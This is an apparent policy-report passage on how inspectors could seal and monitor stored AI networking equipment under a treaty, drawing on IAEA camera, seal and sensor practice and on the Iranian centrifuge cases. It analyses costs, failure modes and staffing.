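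The camera takes still pictures at set intervals, from one second to ten minutes or more. Stills use less battery power than film and are easier to review. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a training course, adds that the system has four separate channels, each with its own interval and trigger. One channel could take a picture every five minutes while another takes one whenever the scene changes or an electronic seal opens.

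The camera encrypts and signs its pictures, much as the IAEA's electronic seals protect their messages. The system also has to reveal whether someone deleted, delayed or replayed a picture, which it could do by signing a running number and the time with each one. A missing picture would then leave a gap in the numbers. If the camera signs the pictures inside its housing, inspectors don't have to trust the cables and computers behind it. Richter's 2008 review, *Containment and Surveillance*, notes that commercial contractors can then repair those parts.

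Inspectors either collect the pictures on site or receive them over a network in Vienna or a regional office. Remote transmission saves travel and lets staff notice failing equipment early. Between 2018 and 2023, the number of facilities the IAEA monitored remotely rose from 137 to 165, while the number of surveillance cameras it maintained at nuclear facilities fell from 1,563 to 1,376, although the agency may not have counted cameras the same way both times. By mid-2025 the IAEA had almost completed its switch to the newest generation of cameras.

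### What a camera could see in the store

Warehouse cameras can record people, vehicles, open doors and moving crates, but not what is inside a closed crate. At nuclear plants, the IAEA can partly solve this problem by installing radiation detectors beside the cameras and comparing the two records. Transceivers emit nothing comparable, and a crate leaving the store would look the same on camera whether it was full or empty.

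A camera can detect a removal more easily than a swap. If someone takes a crate and leaves a gap in the stack, every later picture shows the gap. After a swap, the stack looks as it did before, so the camera has to record the swap in progress. Sandia's rule is that the interval between pictures must be shorter than the fastest possible removal. The camera also needs two pictures of a moving object to show which way it went.

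This rule is easy to follow in a store of spent reactor fuel, where moving anything requires a crane. Gabor Hadfi, who led the IAEA's surveillance team, explained that cameras there can detect suspicious activity even with long intervals between images. But one person could carry a crate of transceivers by hand, since its contents weigh less than 10 kilograms at the 100 grams per module assumed earlier.

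Suppose that person crosses the camera's view in 20 seconds. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes would catch only one crossing in 15, and a host that knew the schedule could avoid every picture. To be sure of catching the person twice, the camera would have to take a picture at least every ten seconds. If the parties bolted the crates into heavy racks or locked them inside freight containers, a thief would need tools, a forklift or a good deal of time, so less frequent pictures would be enough.

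Cameras would also help reveal whether equipment was borrowed for an inspection. Sandia built a video system for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, which carries out unannounced inspections in the two countries. Inspectors can take up to two hours to reach the place they want to see after an inspection is announced, so the cameras take pictures at short intervals to cover that time. Where networking equipment is stored, such a system could show trucks unloading crates just before an inspection.

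### A closed store and a busy one

According to Sandia's course, cameras work best in storage areas where the operator does little that could be mistaken for a removal. A full, closed store of switches would fit. If the host opened it only once a month for fire checks and repairs, inspectors would have only twelve declared visits a year to compare with the pictures, and anyone pictured at another time would need an explanation.

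The store would be much busier while data centres were still filling it. If the example store's 47,360 crates and pallets arrived over 250 working days, about 190 would come in every day. Trucks would leave with empty crates, packing material and rejected equipment. Cameras would clearly show a full crate leaving among the empty ones, but a reviewer would have no reason to pick it out.

The layout of the building could reduce this problem. The host could unload trucks in a separate receiving area with inspectors present, and fill one storage hall at a time. Once a hall was full, the inspectors would seal its doors and watch it as a closed store, even if deliveries to the next hall continued for months. Inside a hall that was still filling, crates should only move inwards, so any crate moving towards the door would be suspicious. Inspectors would open or X-ray everything that left the receiving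 area.

### Blind spots, darkness and lost pictures

The IAEA places cameras in storage areas and at every point nuclear material can pass through, and it sometimes uses fisheye lenses to widen the view. In a warehouse, pillars, racks and tall stacks create blind spots, which change whenever someone rearranges the stacks. Inspectors could look for blind spots by having a colleague carry a crate through the hall while they watch the camera feeds. Covering only the exits takes fewer cameras than covering every aisle, but it would miss a hole cut in a wall behind a stack, or a swap made entirely inside the building with parts brought in earlier.

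A camera with batteries keeps working during a power cut, but the warehouse lights may go out and leave the crates in the dark. The cause might be innocent, such as a failed transformer, and inspectors would have to decide whether to re-check the crates after every long outage. Battery-powered lights or infrared lamps under the inspectors' control would prevent most of these gaps in the footage. The IAEA's catalogue of surveillance equipment includes a high-intensity LED light.

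Lost pictures are less of a problem than they once were. Richter explains that a camera unit with uninterrupted power and its own data storage loses no pictures when the mains supply, the network or the collecting computer fails. The IAEA attributes the high availability of its monitoring systems to redundancy, modular design and preventive maintenance. It also reports that these systems helped maintain continuity of knowledge at facilities its inspectors had trouble reaching, particularly in Ukraine.

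If someone puts a large photograph of an undisturbed stack in front of the lens, the camera will sign its pictures of the photograph as usual, so signatures can't reveal a false scene. Sandia's course therefore includes the scene among the things that inspectors need to authenticate. At the store, two cameras could watch each other as well as the crates. Inspectors could also place lamps among the stacks and change their blinking pattern remotely, because a photograph would not show the changes.

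Cameras and other sensors help only if the host leaves them in place. In June 2022, Iran was removing 27 of the IAEA's cameras, according to the Associated Press article *UN's nuclear watchdog agency says Iran removing 27 surveillance cameras* (2022). The two sides would also have to agree on camera hardware they both trust.

### Who looks at the pictures?

In the 1970s, inspectors sometimes developed surveillance film in their hotel bathtubs before reviewing it. Digital cameras removed that chore but greatly increased the number of pictures. If the example store had 20 cameras, each taking a picture every ten seconds, they would produce about 63 million pictures a year. A reviewer who spent half a second on each would need 8,760 hours, or more than four working years. The IAEA had only around 275 inspectors for the whole world, according to a brochure it published in 2020.

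Software can discard most of the pictures. Richter reports that recording only when the scene changes has cut the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20. In the example, that would leave about 3.2 million pictures and 438 hours of review. The reduction should be much larger in a hall that nobody enters, since almost nothing there changes.

Surveillance footage is harder to review in busy areas. Around 1981 Sandia developed a scanner that projected surveillance film and copied each changed scene to a video disc. It was useful where hardly anything happened, but elsewhere it copied so many scenes that the disc often filled up and the review stopped. A host could exploit the same weakness in a modern system by running a fan beside a loose plastic sheet, or by using flickering lamps, until reviewers grew used to false alarms.

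Newer software uses deep learning, in which a program learns from many examples what to look for. It could distinguish a forklift from a moving shadow, whereas simple motion detection reacts to both. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports that inspectors spend substantially less time on review, and it planned to add a second method of detecting objects. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop*, on a January 2025 meeting, also lists the review of surveillance footage among AI's existing benefits.

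The IAEA does not appear to have published error rates for this software. Time saved is a poor measure of accuracy, because a program that discarded every picture would save the most time. The parties would need to know what share of real removals the software misses and what share of harmless movements it flags. If it flagged 1 per cent of harmless movements, the 47,360 arrivals while the example store was filling would cause about 470 false alarms in a year. A closed store with twelve visits a year and 20 movements per visit would have two or three.

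Training data may also be a problem. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (2024), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists the need for large, unbiased datasets among the challenges for AI in safeguards. Cameras in a closed store would take millions of pictures of motionless crates and almost none of people moving them. Inspectors could stage removals in the real building, by day and night and with different vehicles, then train the software on some of the recordings and test it on others. If it detected all of 59 staged removals that were not in its training data, the parties could be about 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than 5 per cent of similar removals. The test would not show whether the software could detect a method that nobody had thought to stage.

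### Doors, scales, lasers and radio waves

Other sensors can detect movements that a camera misses, and most of them produce far less data. A switch on each door records when the door opens. Sandia once combined radiation detectors with crane monitors that triggered a camera, and a storage site could monitor its forklifts in the same way. These sensors need the same protection as cameras, because an unsigned message that a door is closed is easy to fake.

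A motion sensor on a crate would help detect the theft of the whole crate with its seal intact. Sandia's course describes a radio seal, the T-1, that contains motion and temperature sensors as well as a fibre-optic loop. The IAEA accepted the seal for use at one facility. Fitting one to every crate in the example store would mean maintaining more than 40,000 batteries, so the parties would probably reserve them for freight containers or large racks.

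Scales would be more useful running continuously than as an occasional check. Even if a host has made a dummy crate the right weight, it must lift the original off the rack before putting the dummy in its place. If a rack holds 200 crates of 15 kilograms each (an assumption, like the other weights), removing one reduces the load by half a per cent. Good load sensors under the rack could record that drop even if a substitute of the same weight arrived a minute later. They would not detect someone replacing the contents of a crate in place, one module at a time, if each substitute weighed the same as the module it replaced.

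Lasers can monitor an area without taking pictures of it. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed its laser curtain at five facilities in four states. A curtain across the only aisle leading to a block of crates would detect anyone who walked in, even in complete darkness. Inspectors could also scan a whole hall with a laser on each visit and compare the three-dimensional maps. This would reveal crates that had shifted, but not a crate swapped for an identical one in exactly the same position.

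In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Nature Communications, 2023), Johannes Tobisch and colleagues demonstrated a method that sends gigahertz radio waves through a room and measures how the room, its contents and a set of mirrors scatter and absorb them. The pattern depends on where everything stands and how the mirrors are oriented. Inspectors can record the patterns for many random mirror settings before they leave and keep the record secret. Later they choose one of those settings remotely and compare the new measurement with the old one. The host can't simply replay an earlier signal, because it doesn't know which setting the inspectors will choose.

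The experiment showed that such measurements can confirm remotely that nobody has disturbed a room. The researchers suggest using the method for arms-control treaties and for securing data centres. The method also reveals less than a camera does, so a host might accept it more readily.

In a store of networking equipment, each authorised visit would change the radio pattern, so the inspectors would have to record new references afterwards. A pallet that settled by itself might also cause a false alarm. Radio waves don't pass through closed metal crates, so the pattern would barely change if the host swapped a crate's contents and put the crate back exactly where it was. The method therefore suits a sealed hall that nobody needs to enter for months, and the crates would still need their own seals.

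### When two systems fail together

The IAEA protects spent fuel with two systems at once, which it calls dual containment and surveillance. The two systems must cover each plausible way of removing the material and work independently, so that no single weakness could defeat both. A seal and a camera are a typical pair. In the year to mid-2025, the agency approved a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

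Using cameras with seals makes theft harder because the host has to defeat both systems during the same theft. It also saves inspectors work. If a camera fails for a week but the seals on the crates are intact, inspectors can still rely on their earlier count. With only one system, they would have to open a large sample of crates after every failure.

Suppose a camera system misses 10 per cent of secret entries and a seal system also misses 10 per cent. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both miss an entry is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But a single event can disable both systems, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A power cut might darken the hall and stop the door switches, or one corrupt technician might have access to both systems.

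Let p be the share of entries that each system misses, and c the share that both miss because of a common cause. In the remaining cases, each system misses an entry with probability (p − c)/(1 − c), and we assume that these failures are independent. The chance that both miss an entry is then

c + (p − c)²/(1 − c)

With p at 10 per cent, the results are:

| Entries missed through a common cause (c) | Entries missed by both systems |
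|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10.0% |

If half of each system's failures have a common cause, the pair misses more than five times as many entries as multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Adding a third system with the same weakness would reduce the share of missed entries only from 5.3 to 5.0 per cent, while three independent systems would miss only 0.1 per cent. Money for a third sensor would be better spent on removing the common cause.

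Some causes that can make seals and cameras fail together are easy to overlook. Using a seal to trigger a camera reduces the number of pictures, but if the camera works only when the seal detects an opening, a host that defeats the seal also defeats the camera. The camera should therefore also take pictures on a timer, which the four channels of the IAEA's system allow. Two cameras of the same model may have the same software flaw. Even a good camera and a good seal share a weakness if the same overworked inspector reviews both and dismisses every anomaly.

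The 10 per cent figures are assumptions, and the real ones would be hard to measure. Richter argues that no detection probability can be determined for facilities where inspectors make only qualitative checks or no measurements. He also reports that a European working group had returned to the problem of how to assess the performance of seals and cameras. A host can also wait to enter until a storm, a power cut or a software update weakens both systems, so its chance of going undetected may be higher than the average miss rate suggests.

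A sensible setup for the store would pair a passive seal on each crate with a battery-powered camera over the aisle, since the seal needs no power, light or network. Inspectors would still have to keep the seal and camera records separate and have different people check each set.

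## What must the host and the inspectors each accept?

The inspectors' seals, cameras and test instruments would spend years in a building the host controls, next to equipment the host owns and may hope to use again. Inspectors need to know that their instruments work and that the host hasn't altered them. The host needs to know that the instruments don't collect its secrets or damage its equipment. Arms-control specialists call the inspectors' assurance authentication and the host's certification.

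The host's and the inspectors' needs conflict because whichever side examines an instrument last, the other has reason to doubt it.

### What arms-control projects learned

Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied, in the Trilateral Initiative, how inspectors could verify plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked. The experts concluded that a raw measurement could reveal secrets, so they put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. This device compares the hidden measurement with agreed limits and displays only "pass" or "fail". It would check that plutonium was present, that it was weapons grade and that its amount exceeded an agreed minimum.

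The barrier protected the host but made authentication harder, because a host can easily rig a box that shows only a green light. The experts considered two remedies. The IAEA could build the system and let the states review it, but a review might take 18 months. Or the states could build several copies, and the IAEA would take one away to examine and seal the rest. The experts thought the second option more workable but never put it into practice. Thomas Shea led the IAEA's office for the project, and his *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, lists the authentication of instruments among the unresolved issues.

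Britain and Norway later worked on the problem in practice, jointly designing an information barrier from ordinary commercial parts and building two prototypes. The inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, and could then examine the one it had removed. The prototypes detected radioactive cobalt in a mock weapon, not real plutonium.

The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) lists three exercises in which participants practised inspecting a sensitive site. In the second, British participants played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons and monitored the dismantling of a mock weapon in Norway (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). The countries exchanged roles for the third. In a similar exercise, the United States and Britain first had to negotiate which measuring and sealing equipment to use, according to *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*.

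These projects suggest that a host can admit foreign inspectors to a secret site if both sides prepare carefully. An earlier British mock inspection in a working warhead plant in 2002 supported the same conclusion but disrupted operations considerably. The Norwegian experts found that simple, familiar equipment was easier for both sides to accept. However, all these countries are allies, so the exercises are weak evidence of what rivals would accept. Reistad and Elbahtimy, in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, add that protecting secrets probably makes complete confidence impossible or very hard to reach.

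### Equipment that both sides can trust

For a store of networking equipment, the parties could combine the usual remedies as follows:

1. They agree on a simple design for each camera, seal reader and test instrument, and have a manufacturer build more units than they need.
2. Each side picks some units at random and takes them apart in its own laboratory. Those units never go into service, because whoever opened them could have changed them.
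3. The inspectors pick the units they will use at random from the rest.
4. Both sides put their own seals on the chosen equipment and on the cabinet where it stays between visits. They open the cabinet only together.

Random choice works because the host can't know which units the inspectors will use. Suppose the manufacturer builds ten cameras and the host secretly alters some of them. The inspectors randomly pick one to use and one to take apart. The host succeeds if the camera in use is altered and the one taken apart isn't. Its best strategy is to alter five, which gives it a chance of 5/10 × 5/9, or 28 per cent. If the inspectors take four apart, the host's best chance drops to 11 per cent.

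This calculation assumes that the laboratory finds every alteration, which is optimistic for complex electronics. Researchers have hidden weaknesses in chips by changing only the impurities in the silicon, not the circuit layout. The parties would therefore do better with a plain light meter than with an instrument that contains a large processor.

The IAEA already faces part of this problem. It reports that some of the seals it checks protect its own equipment, and that state authorities supply some of the cameras they use jointly with the agency.

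The host's technicians could also run the tests while inspectors choose the items, watch the tests and record the results. The IAEA's *Safeguards* (2022), an issue of the agency's magazine, describes inspectors asking a plant's operator to move a fuel assembly so they can check it. A technician could swap a transceiver while carrying it to the test bench, so the inspectors would have to keep it in sight. They could also mix some broken transceivers of their own in with the stored ones. If the bench passed a broken one, they would know not to rely on the bench.

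### What the host would fear

Switches are less sensitive than warheads. Companies sell most of them openly, so inspectors could usually measure them without an information barrier. A used switch may still contain passwords, network addresses and routing settings, which the host should erase before packing it. A company that designs its own switches might also want to hide their circuit boards from a competitor's government.

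Sabotage is probably the greater worry. An instrument connected to a switch's management port might install altered firmware, and a tester might rewrite a transceiver's memory, as commercial programming boxes do. Someone could also hide a small electronic implant inside a switch. If the agreement ended and the host put the switch back into service, the implant might copy or interrupt network traffic.

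A cautious host might allow inspectors to check the seals but not to open the crates. The inspectors couldn't accept this, because an intact seal doesn't rule out a swap.

As a compromise, the inspectors could connect only to the ports that carry ordinary data, which is enough to test whether a switch or transceiver works at full speed. The host's staff would handle the management port and could reinstall the firmware after each test. Reinstalling it would not remove a physical implant, so the host would also need to watch the inspectors' hands.

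If the host still didn't trust the equipment after testing, it could give up the tested items. Suppose inspectors test one transceiver from each of 299 crates and one switch from each of 293 pallets every year, the sample sizes calculated earlier. At $1,200 per transceiver and $40,000 per switch, replacing the tested items would cost about $12 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of the value of the store. The host would have to destroy them in front of the inspectors. Otherwise, it could use the tests as an excuse to take working equipment out of the store.

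*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that states have accepted comparable risks before. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The argument concerns inspections of AI chips and depends on methods that protect the host's data. Baker also points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The parties could likewise begin with one small store and practise on equipment that neither side much minds losing.

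### When a seal looks wrong

Suppose an inspector photographs the seal on a crate and part of its pattern doesn't match the reference picture. A forklift may have scraped it, or someone may have opened the crate. The parties could handle the case in four steps:

1. The inspector reports the mismatch the same day, photographs the seal and the crate from all sides, and puts a temporary second seal across the lid. From then on, nobody can open the crate unnoticed while the two sides talk.
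2. The host has a fixed time, perhaps three days, to explain what happened. The inspectors compare its explanation with the camera pictures, the door records and the condition of neighbouring crates.
3. Whatever the explanation, both sides open the crate together. The inspectors count the 96 transceivers, compare their tags with the records and test them.
4. If everything is in order, the inspectors attach a new seal, take new reference pictures and send the old seal to a laboratory. The case stays on file, because several similar scrapes in one aisle might mean more than one.

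The third step matters most, because even a convincing explanation doesn't show what is in the crate. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, described a similar order of work in June 2026, saying that inspectors returning to Iran would first check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

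The parties also need to agree in advance what happens if the host refuses to open a crate or its contents are wrong. The Trilateral Initiative ended without settling how to resolve an anomaly, or what status the remaining items would have in the meantime. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Without such a rule, a host that had emptied a crate would always do better to argue about access than to open it.

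### The cost of false alarms

Opening a suspicious crate and testing all its transceivers would take 5.3 hours at the speeds assumed earlier, or about one day for a pair of inspectors. Teams usually have at least two. The IAEA describes a typical inspection day as including a drive that may last hours, half an hour at security, a meeting, a records review and then four to six hours of work in the facility.

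If 1 per cent of the example store's 47,360 crate and pallet seals looked suspicious each year, there would be about 474 cases. A pair of inspectors working five hours a day would need about 490 days, or 980 inspector-days, to resolve them. The true rate is unknown, and it could be far higher for a design that ages badly, like the Puck prototype.

False alarms also cause political problems. If inspectors treated every scraped seal as evidence of cheating, the host would soon have grounds to call them hostile, and other countries might stop taking their reports seriously. But if inspectors grew used to harmless alarms, the host could hide real tampering among them. A yearly total of 474 alarms would vary by about 22 through chance alone. If the host tampered with another 41 crates, the total would rise to 515, which inspectors might mistake for chance variation.

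Inspectors could reduce the work by opening only a random sample of the suspicious crates and pallets. If they opened one in ten, they would have about a 99 per cent chance of opening at least one of the 41, assuming all 41 seals looked suspicious. If the host worked carefully and only five looked suspicious, the chance would fall to 41 per cent. Sampling would still be much safer than accepting the host's explanations, and inspectors could open more whenever the number of alarms rose above an agreed level.

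### How many seals and inspectors?

The number of seals depends mainly on what they close. Suppose a freight container holds either 20 pallets or 64 crates, instead of the 200 crates assumed earlier, to leave room for inspectors to reach them. The store's 40,960 crates would fill 640 containers and its 6,400 pallets another 320, so 960 seals, one on each container, would cover everything.

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals worldwide in 2025, the latest figure for comparison. The store would have almost twice that many crate and pallet seals, and its 960 container seals would equal about 4 per cent of the IAEA figure.

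Older sources give two figures for the number of seals in 2021. The larger, about 27,900, covers all types of seal, while the smaller, over 17,000, covers only passive seals. The IAEA gives both in the same issue of its magazine. NEI Magazine, a trade publication, repeats the smaller number without the word "passive", which makes it look like a total.

We estimate the staff needed by assuming that inspectors work in pairs for five hours a day and open the 299 crates and 293 pallets in the yearly sample. We also assume that checking a seal or testing a transceiver takes three minutes, and that opening a crate, pallet or freight container takes half an hour, as does testing a switch.

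| Yearly work, in inspector-days | Seals on crates and pallets | Seals on freight containers |
|---|---|---|
| Check every seal once | 947 | 19 |
| Open the sample and test one item in each | 183 | 183 |
| Open freight containers to reach the sample | 0 | 87 |
| Total | 1,130 | 289 |

In 2021, the IAEA's roughly 280 inspectors spent over 14,600 days in the field, or about 52 each. At that rate, the store would need about 22 inspectors if the seals were on every crate and pallet, or about 6 if they were on containers instead.

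Sealing containers saves less work than one might expect from the number of seals. A random sample of 592 crates and pallets would be spread over about 435 of the 960 containers, so inspectors would break and replace almost half the container seals every year. Opening a container also exposes more equipment than opening a single crate or pallet. One container of crates holds the optics for 1,024 accelerators, and one container of pallets holds the switches for 2,048.

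Container seals don't reduce the work of resolving false alarms either. If 1 per cent of the seals looked suspicious, there would be only about ten cases a year, but those containers would hold as many crates and pallets as the earlier 474 cases involved. A reasonable compromise would be a good seal on each container and a cheap numbered seal on each crate inside. Inspectors would check the crate seals only when they opened the container.

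The seals themselves are cheap. Sandia researchers told NEI Magazine that a metal cap costs perhaps a dollar in materials, a COBRA seal about $100 and an electronic seal a few thousand dollars. Seals at $100 each would cost $4.7 million for all the crates and pallets, and $96,000 for the containers. Electronic seals at an assumed $3,000 each would cost $142 million for the crates and pallets, and $2.9 million for the containers.

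Cheap seals can still require expensive labour to check. The researchers said that examining returned metal caps takes about two IAEA staff. If those two handle most of the 17,000 passive seals verified each year, checking 47,360 a year would take five or six people.

The IAEA's budget gives a rough idea of the total cost of an inspection. In 2023, the IAEA had €162 million for safeguards in its regular budget and €28 million in extra contributions. It spent 14,302 days in the field for verification, so the total was about €13,300 per field day. That includes laboratories, satellite images and the rest of its 848 safeguards staff. According to the IAEA (2024), field days include not only routine inspections but also checks of a facility's design and visits under the agency's wider rights of access.

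At that price, the example store would cost about €15 million a year with seals on every crate and pallet, or €3.8 million with seals on containers. Both amounts are small compared with the $6.8 billion of equipment in the store. Baker similarly estimated that inspections of AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

Hosting inspectors costs money too. In the 1990s, the US Department of Energy estimated that routine inspections of a warhead dismantling plant would cost $120,000 to $200,000 each, and that a permanent team would cost $5.5 million a year. Inspections of a warehouse should cost less, because the host has fewer secrets to hide before each visit.

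### Seals applied by the host's staff

The first year would be much harder than the later ones. At 30 seconds each, attaching and photographing tags on the store's 3.9 million transceivers would take inspectors 32,768 hours. That is over 6,500 days for one inspector working five hours a day, or almost half the time all the IAEA's inspectors spend in the field in a year. The host's staff would have to do much of this work while a few inspectors watched.

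The host's staff could also apply some of the seals. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, the IAEA lets operators either apply seals or remove them, but not both. An operator allowed to do both could open a container, take something out and close it again with a genuine new seal. Under this rule, inspectors have to be present for every shipment, either when the container is sealed or when the seal is removed.

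Inspectors should check networking equipment when it arrives at the store. There may be dozens of data centres but only one store, so checking there would require fewer inspectors. The host's staff would pack and seal the crates at each data centre. When the crates arrive, the inspectors would check the seals, test a random sample of the contents and attach their own seals. The inspectors should also count the unused seals at each data centre, because the host could use a missing one to reseal a crate during the journey.

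The spent-fuel repository that Sandia studied has a harder problem, because nobody can check a canister again after the operator buries it. Inspectors at the store could reopen any crate they doubted, so they could tolerate more packing mistakes by the host's staff. They would lose that advantage if the host could refuse to let them reopen crates.

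## What happened when equipment was sealed and watched in Iran, Iraq and North Korea?

Governments have taken back sealed equipment before, usually openly. The IAEA sealed centrifuge parts in Iran and nuclear plants in North Korea, and both governments told the agency beforehand that they wanted the seals off. In Iraq, UN inspectors tagged factory equipment and the IAEA sealed bunkers full of explosives, but the inspectors had to leave just before the 2003 war. These cases are the closest precedents for storing AI networking equipment under seal, though none involved computer equipment.

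### Iran's centrifuge parts, 2003–2006

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, which reactors use at low concentrations and weapons at high ones. Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material. A centrifuge is equipment, like a network switch, so the IAEA could seal centrifuge parts only because Iran agreed.

In October 2003 Iran pledged to suspend enrichment, but the two sides disagreed about what it covered. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, reported that Iran went on assembling centrifuges until mid-January 2004 and making parts until February, and maintained that the agreement allowed this. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), Iran's formal notice in December covered running, testing and installing centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site. On 24 February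 Iran extended the suspension to assembling centrifuges and making parts, and offered to store under IAEA seal any parts from contracts it could not stop. An agreement on networking equipment could cause a similar dispute if it covered switches in use but not those on order.

This first suspension of manufacturing lasted only a few months. On 23 June 2004 Iran wrote that it would resume making and assembling centrifuges from 29 June, "under IAEA supervision". It listed the seals to be removed, and the IAEA agreed that the operator could remove them without an inspector present. In July Iran handed back 40 seals from Natanz and two other sites. CBS News, however, reported diplomats as saying that an angry Iran had broken the seals, though they also warned against comparing this with what North Korea had done.

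By mid-August Iran had assembled and tested about 70 new rotors, the spinning tubes inside centrifuges, and had shown them to inspectors. The IAEA had proposed sealing them, but Iran had not accepted. The agency reported that without such seals its supervision "cannot be considered effective". Inspectors could not be sure that there were no other rotors, or that these would stay where they were.

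Iran suspended the work again in November 2004, and this time the seals stayed on for about a year. According to an IAEA (2006) statement, they covered centrifuge parts, special steel and aluminium, equipment for making and checking parts, some of the equipment at the Natanz pilot plant, and two cylinders of uranium gas. In *Iran's Next Steps*, Albright and Hinderstein (2006) of the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, put the number of seals at 52.

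On 3 January 2006 Iran announced that it would resume research. On 7 January it asked the IAEA to remove the seals, and on 10 and 11 January Iran removed them itself while inspectors watched. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) reports that Iran fed uranium gas into a single centrifuge on 11 February, a month after the last seal came off. It began feeding a group of ten on 15 February and was testing a group of 20 under vacuum on 22 February. Iran planned to start installing the first 3,000 machines at a much larger plant before the end of the year.

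The IAEA could date these steps because it still had seals and cameras on the enrichment process at the pilot plant. By the end of January it had also put the two gas cylinders back under containment and surveillance. But it could no longer effectively monitor work elsewhere, because none of the parts or raw materials were under seal. The store would need a similar second layer of monitoring, on the accelerators, so that if a host openly emptied the store, inspectors could still see whether anyone was connecting the accelerators into a large cluster.

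Even when all the seals were in place, they covered only equipment the IAEA knew about. Iran had hidden much of its programme until October 2003. It had bought 500 sets of centrifuge parts through a smuggling network in the mid-1990s, and in 2006 the IAEA was still waiting to learn when the shipments had arrived and what was in them. The agency also asked about Iran's 2003 inquiries about buying 900 magnets suitable for a more advanced centrifuge, and Iran replied that it had never ordered or received them. Iran dealt openly with the sealed equipment, and its proven secrecy concerned equipment and activities it had not declared.

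### The centrifuge store at Natanz

The 2015 nuclear deal (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) produced the closest precedent so far for a monitored equipment store. Iran removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and stored the surplus at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. It could withdraw machines to replace failed ones, so inspectors had to account for legitimate removals. Inspectors would face the same problem at a networking equipment store that supplied spare parts for inference clusters, where a host might try to hide extra removals among the permitted ones.

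The United States left the deal in 2018. From 2019, Iran exceeded the deal's limits in a series of announced steps and put stored centrifuges back into use. Nobody appears to have reported a secret removal from the Natanz store. This is only mildly encouraging, because a secret removal would have put Iran's sanctions relief at risk while the deal held, and afterwards Iran could take the machines openly.

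### Cameras whose pictures stayed in Iran

Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the nuclear deal on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that had given inspectors wider access. The IAEA's cameras stayed in place and, under an arrangement that the IAEA (2022) describes, kept recording. The data remained in storage so that the agency could later fill the gap in its knowledge. Iran's acting ambassador said that the agency would not get the recordings until Iran had returned to full compliance with the deal, according to Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*.

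The plan depended on the recordings surviving, and some from a workshop at Karaj did not. The workshop made rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints that connect sections of a rotor. In June 2021 an apparent attack destroyed one of the four IAEA cameras there, and Iran then removed all four. The newspaper Israel Hayom (2022) reported the following February that the destroyed camera's footage was still missing, although the IAEA and Western governments had demanded that Iran find it.

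Iran gave more than one reason for keeping the cameras out. Karimi and Debre report in *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras* that the nuclear chief presented the removal as a response to other countries' failure to honour the deal. In September 2021 Iran agreed to let inspectors service the cameras at its nuclear sites, then excluded Karaj because of what it called security and judicial investigations, according to the Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation.

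The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* cites a Wall Street Journal article in which officials said that Iran had made parts for about 170 centrifuges at the workshop since August. The IAEA could not verify whether production had resumed. It could see new centrifuges at two enrichment plants, but its report did not indicate where Iran had made them.

Karaj comes closest of the Iranian episodes to a secret diversion. The inspectors knew at the time that they had lost their view of the workshop, but not what happened there afterwards. They also could not tell whether the missing footage had been lost in the attack or taken by someone. A host could create the same doubt about stored networking equipment by starting a small fire near a camera. Sending signed pictures out of the country as the camera takes them would largely prevent this.

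In December 2021 Iran agreed to new cameras at Karaj. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, hoped they would help the agency "put the story back together", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Iran soon decided to move production elsewhere. The IAEA reported that on 22 January 2022 inspectors stopped production at Karaj by sealing every production machine, then took down the cameras, and two days later set up cameras in a new workshop at Isfahan.

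The sealed machines had reached Natanz by April. Inspectors installed cameras around them on 12 April and only then removed the seals, according to the IAEA (2022). Iran said the machines were running the next day. The handover was good because the machines were always under a seal or a camera, and the parties could follow the same sequence when moving switches between halls or sites. But it worked only because Iran cooperated, and the agency still could not see the new cameras' pictures.

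On 8 June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to remove its cameras. Over the next three days the IAEA took down 27 cameras, along with instruments that measured uranium enrichment at Natanz and flows at a heavy-water plant. According to the agency, its own staff removed the cameras, although press reports at the time said Iran had removed them.

### What the IAEA cannot reconstruct

Even before that request, the agency had concluded that it could not recover full continuity of knowledge about the production of rotor tubes and bellows since 23 February 2021. According to the IAEA (2022), the new cameras would at least have let it check whether a later Iranian declaration was consistent with the other evidence, but there were no new recordings after June 2022.

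Inspectors don't know how many parts Iran made. If they returned and counted 10,000 centrifuges at declared sites, they still wouldn't know whether Iran had another 2,000 elsewhere (both numbers are illustrative). Iran could help by providing production records and purchase orders for raw materials, but inspectors would have to decide whether to believe these documents.

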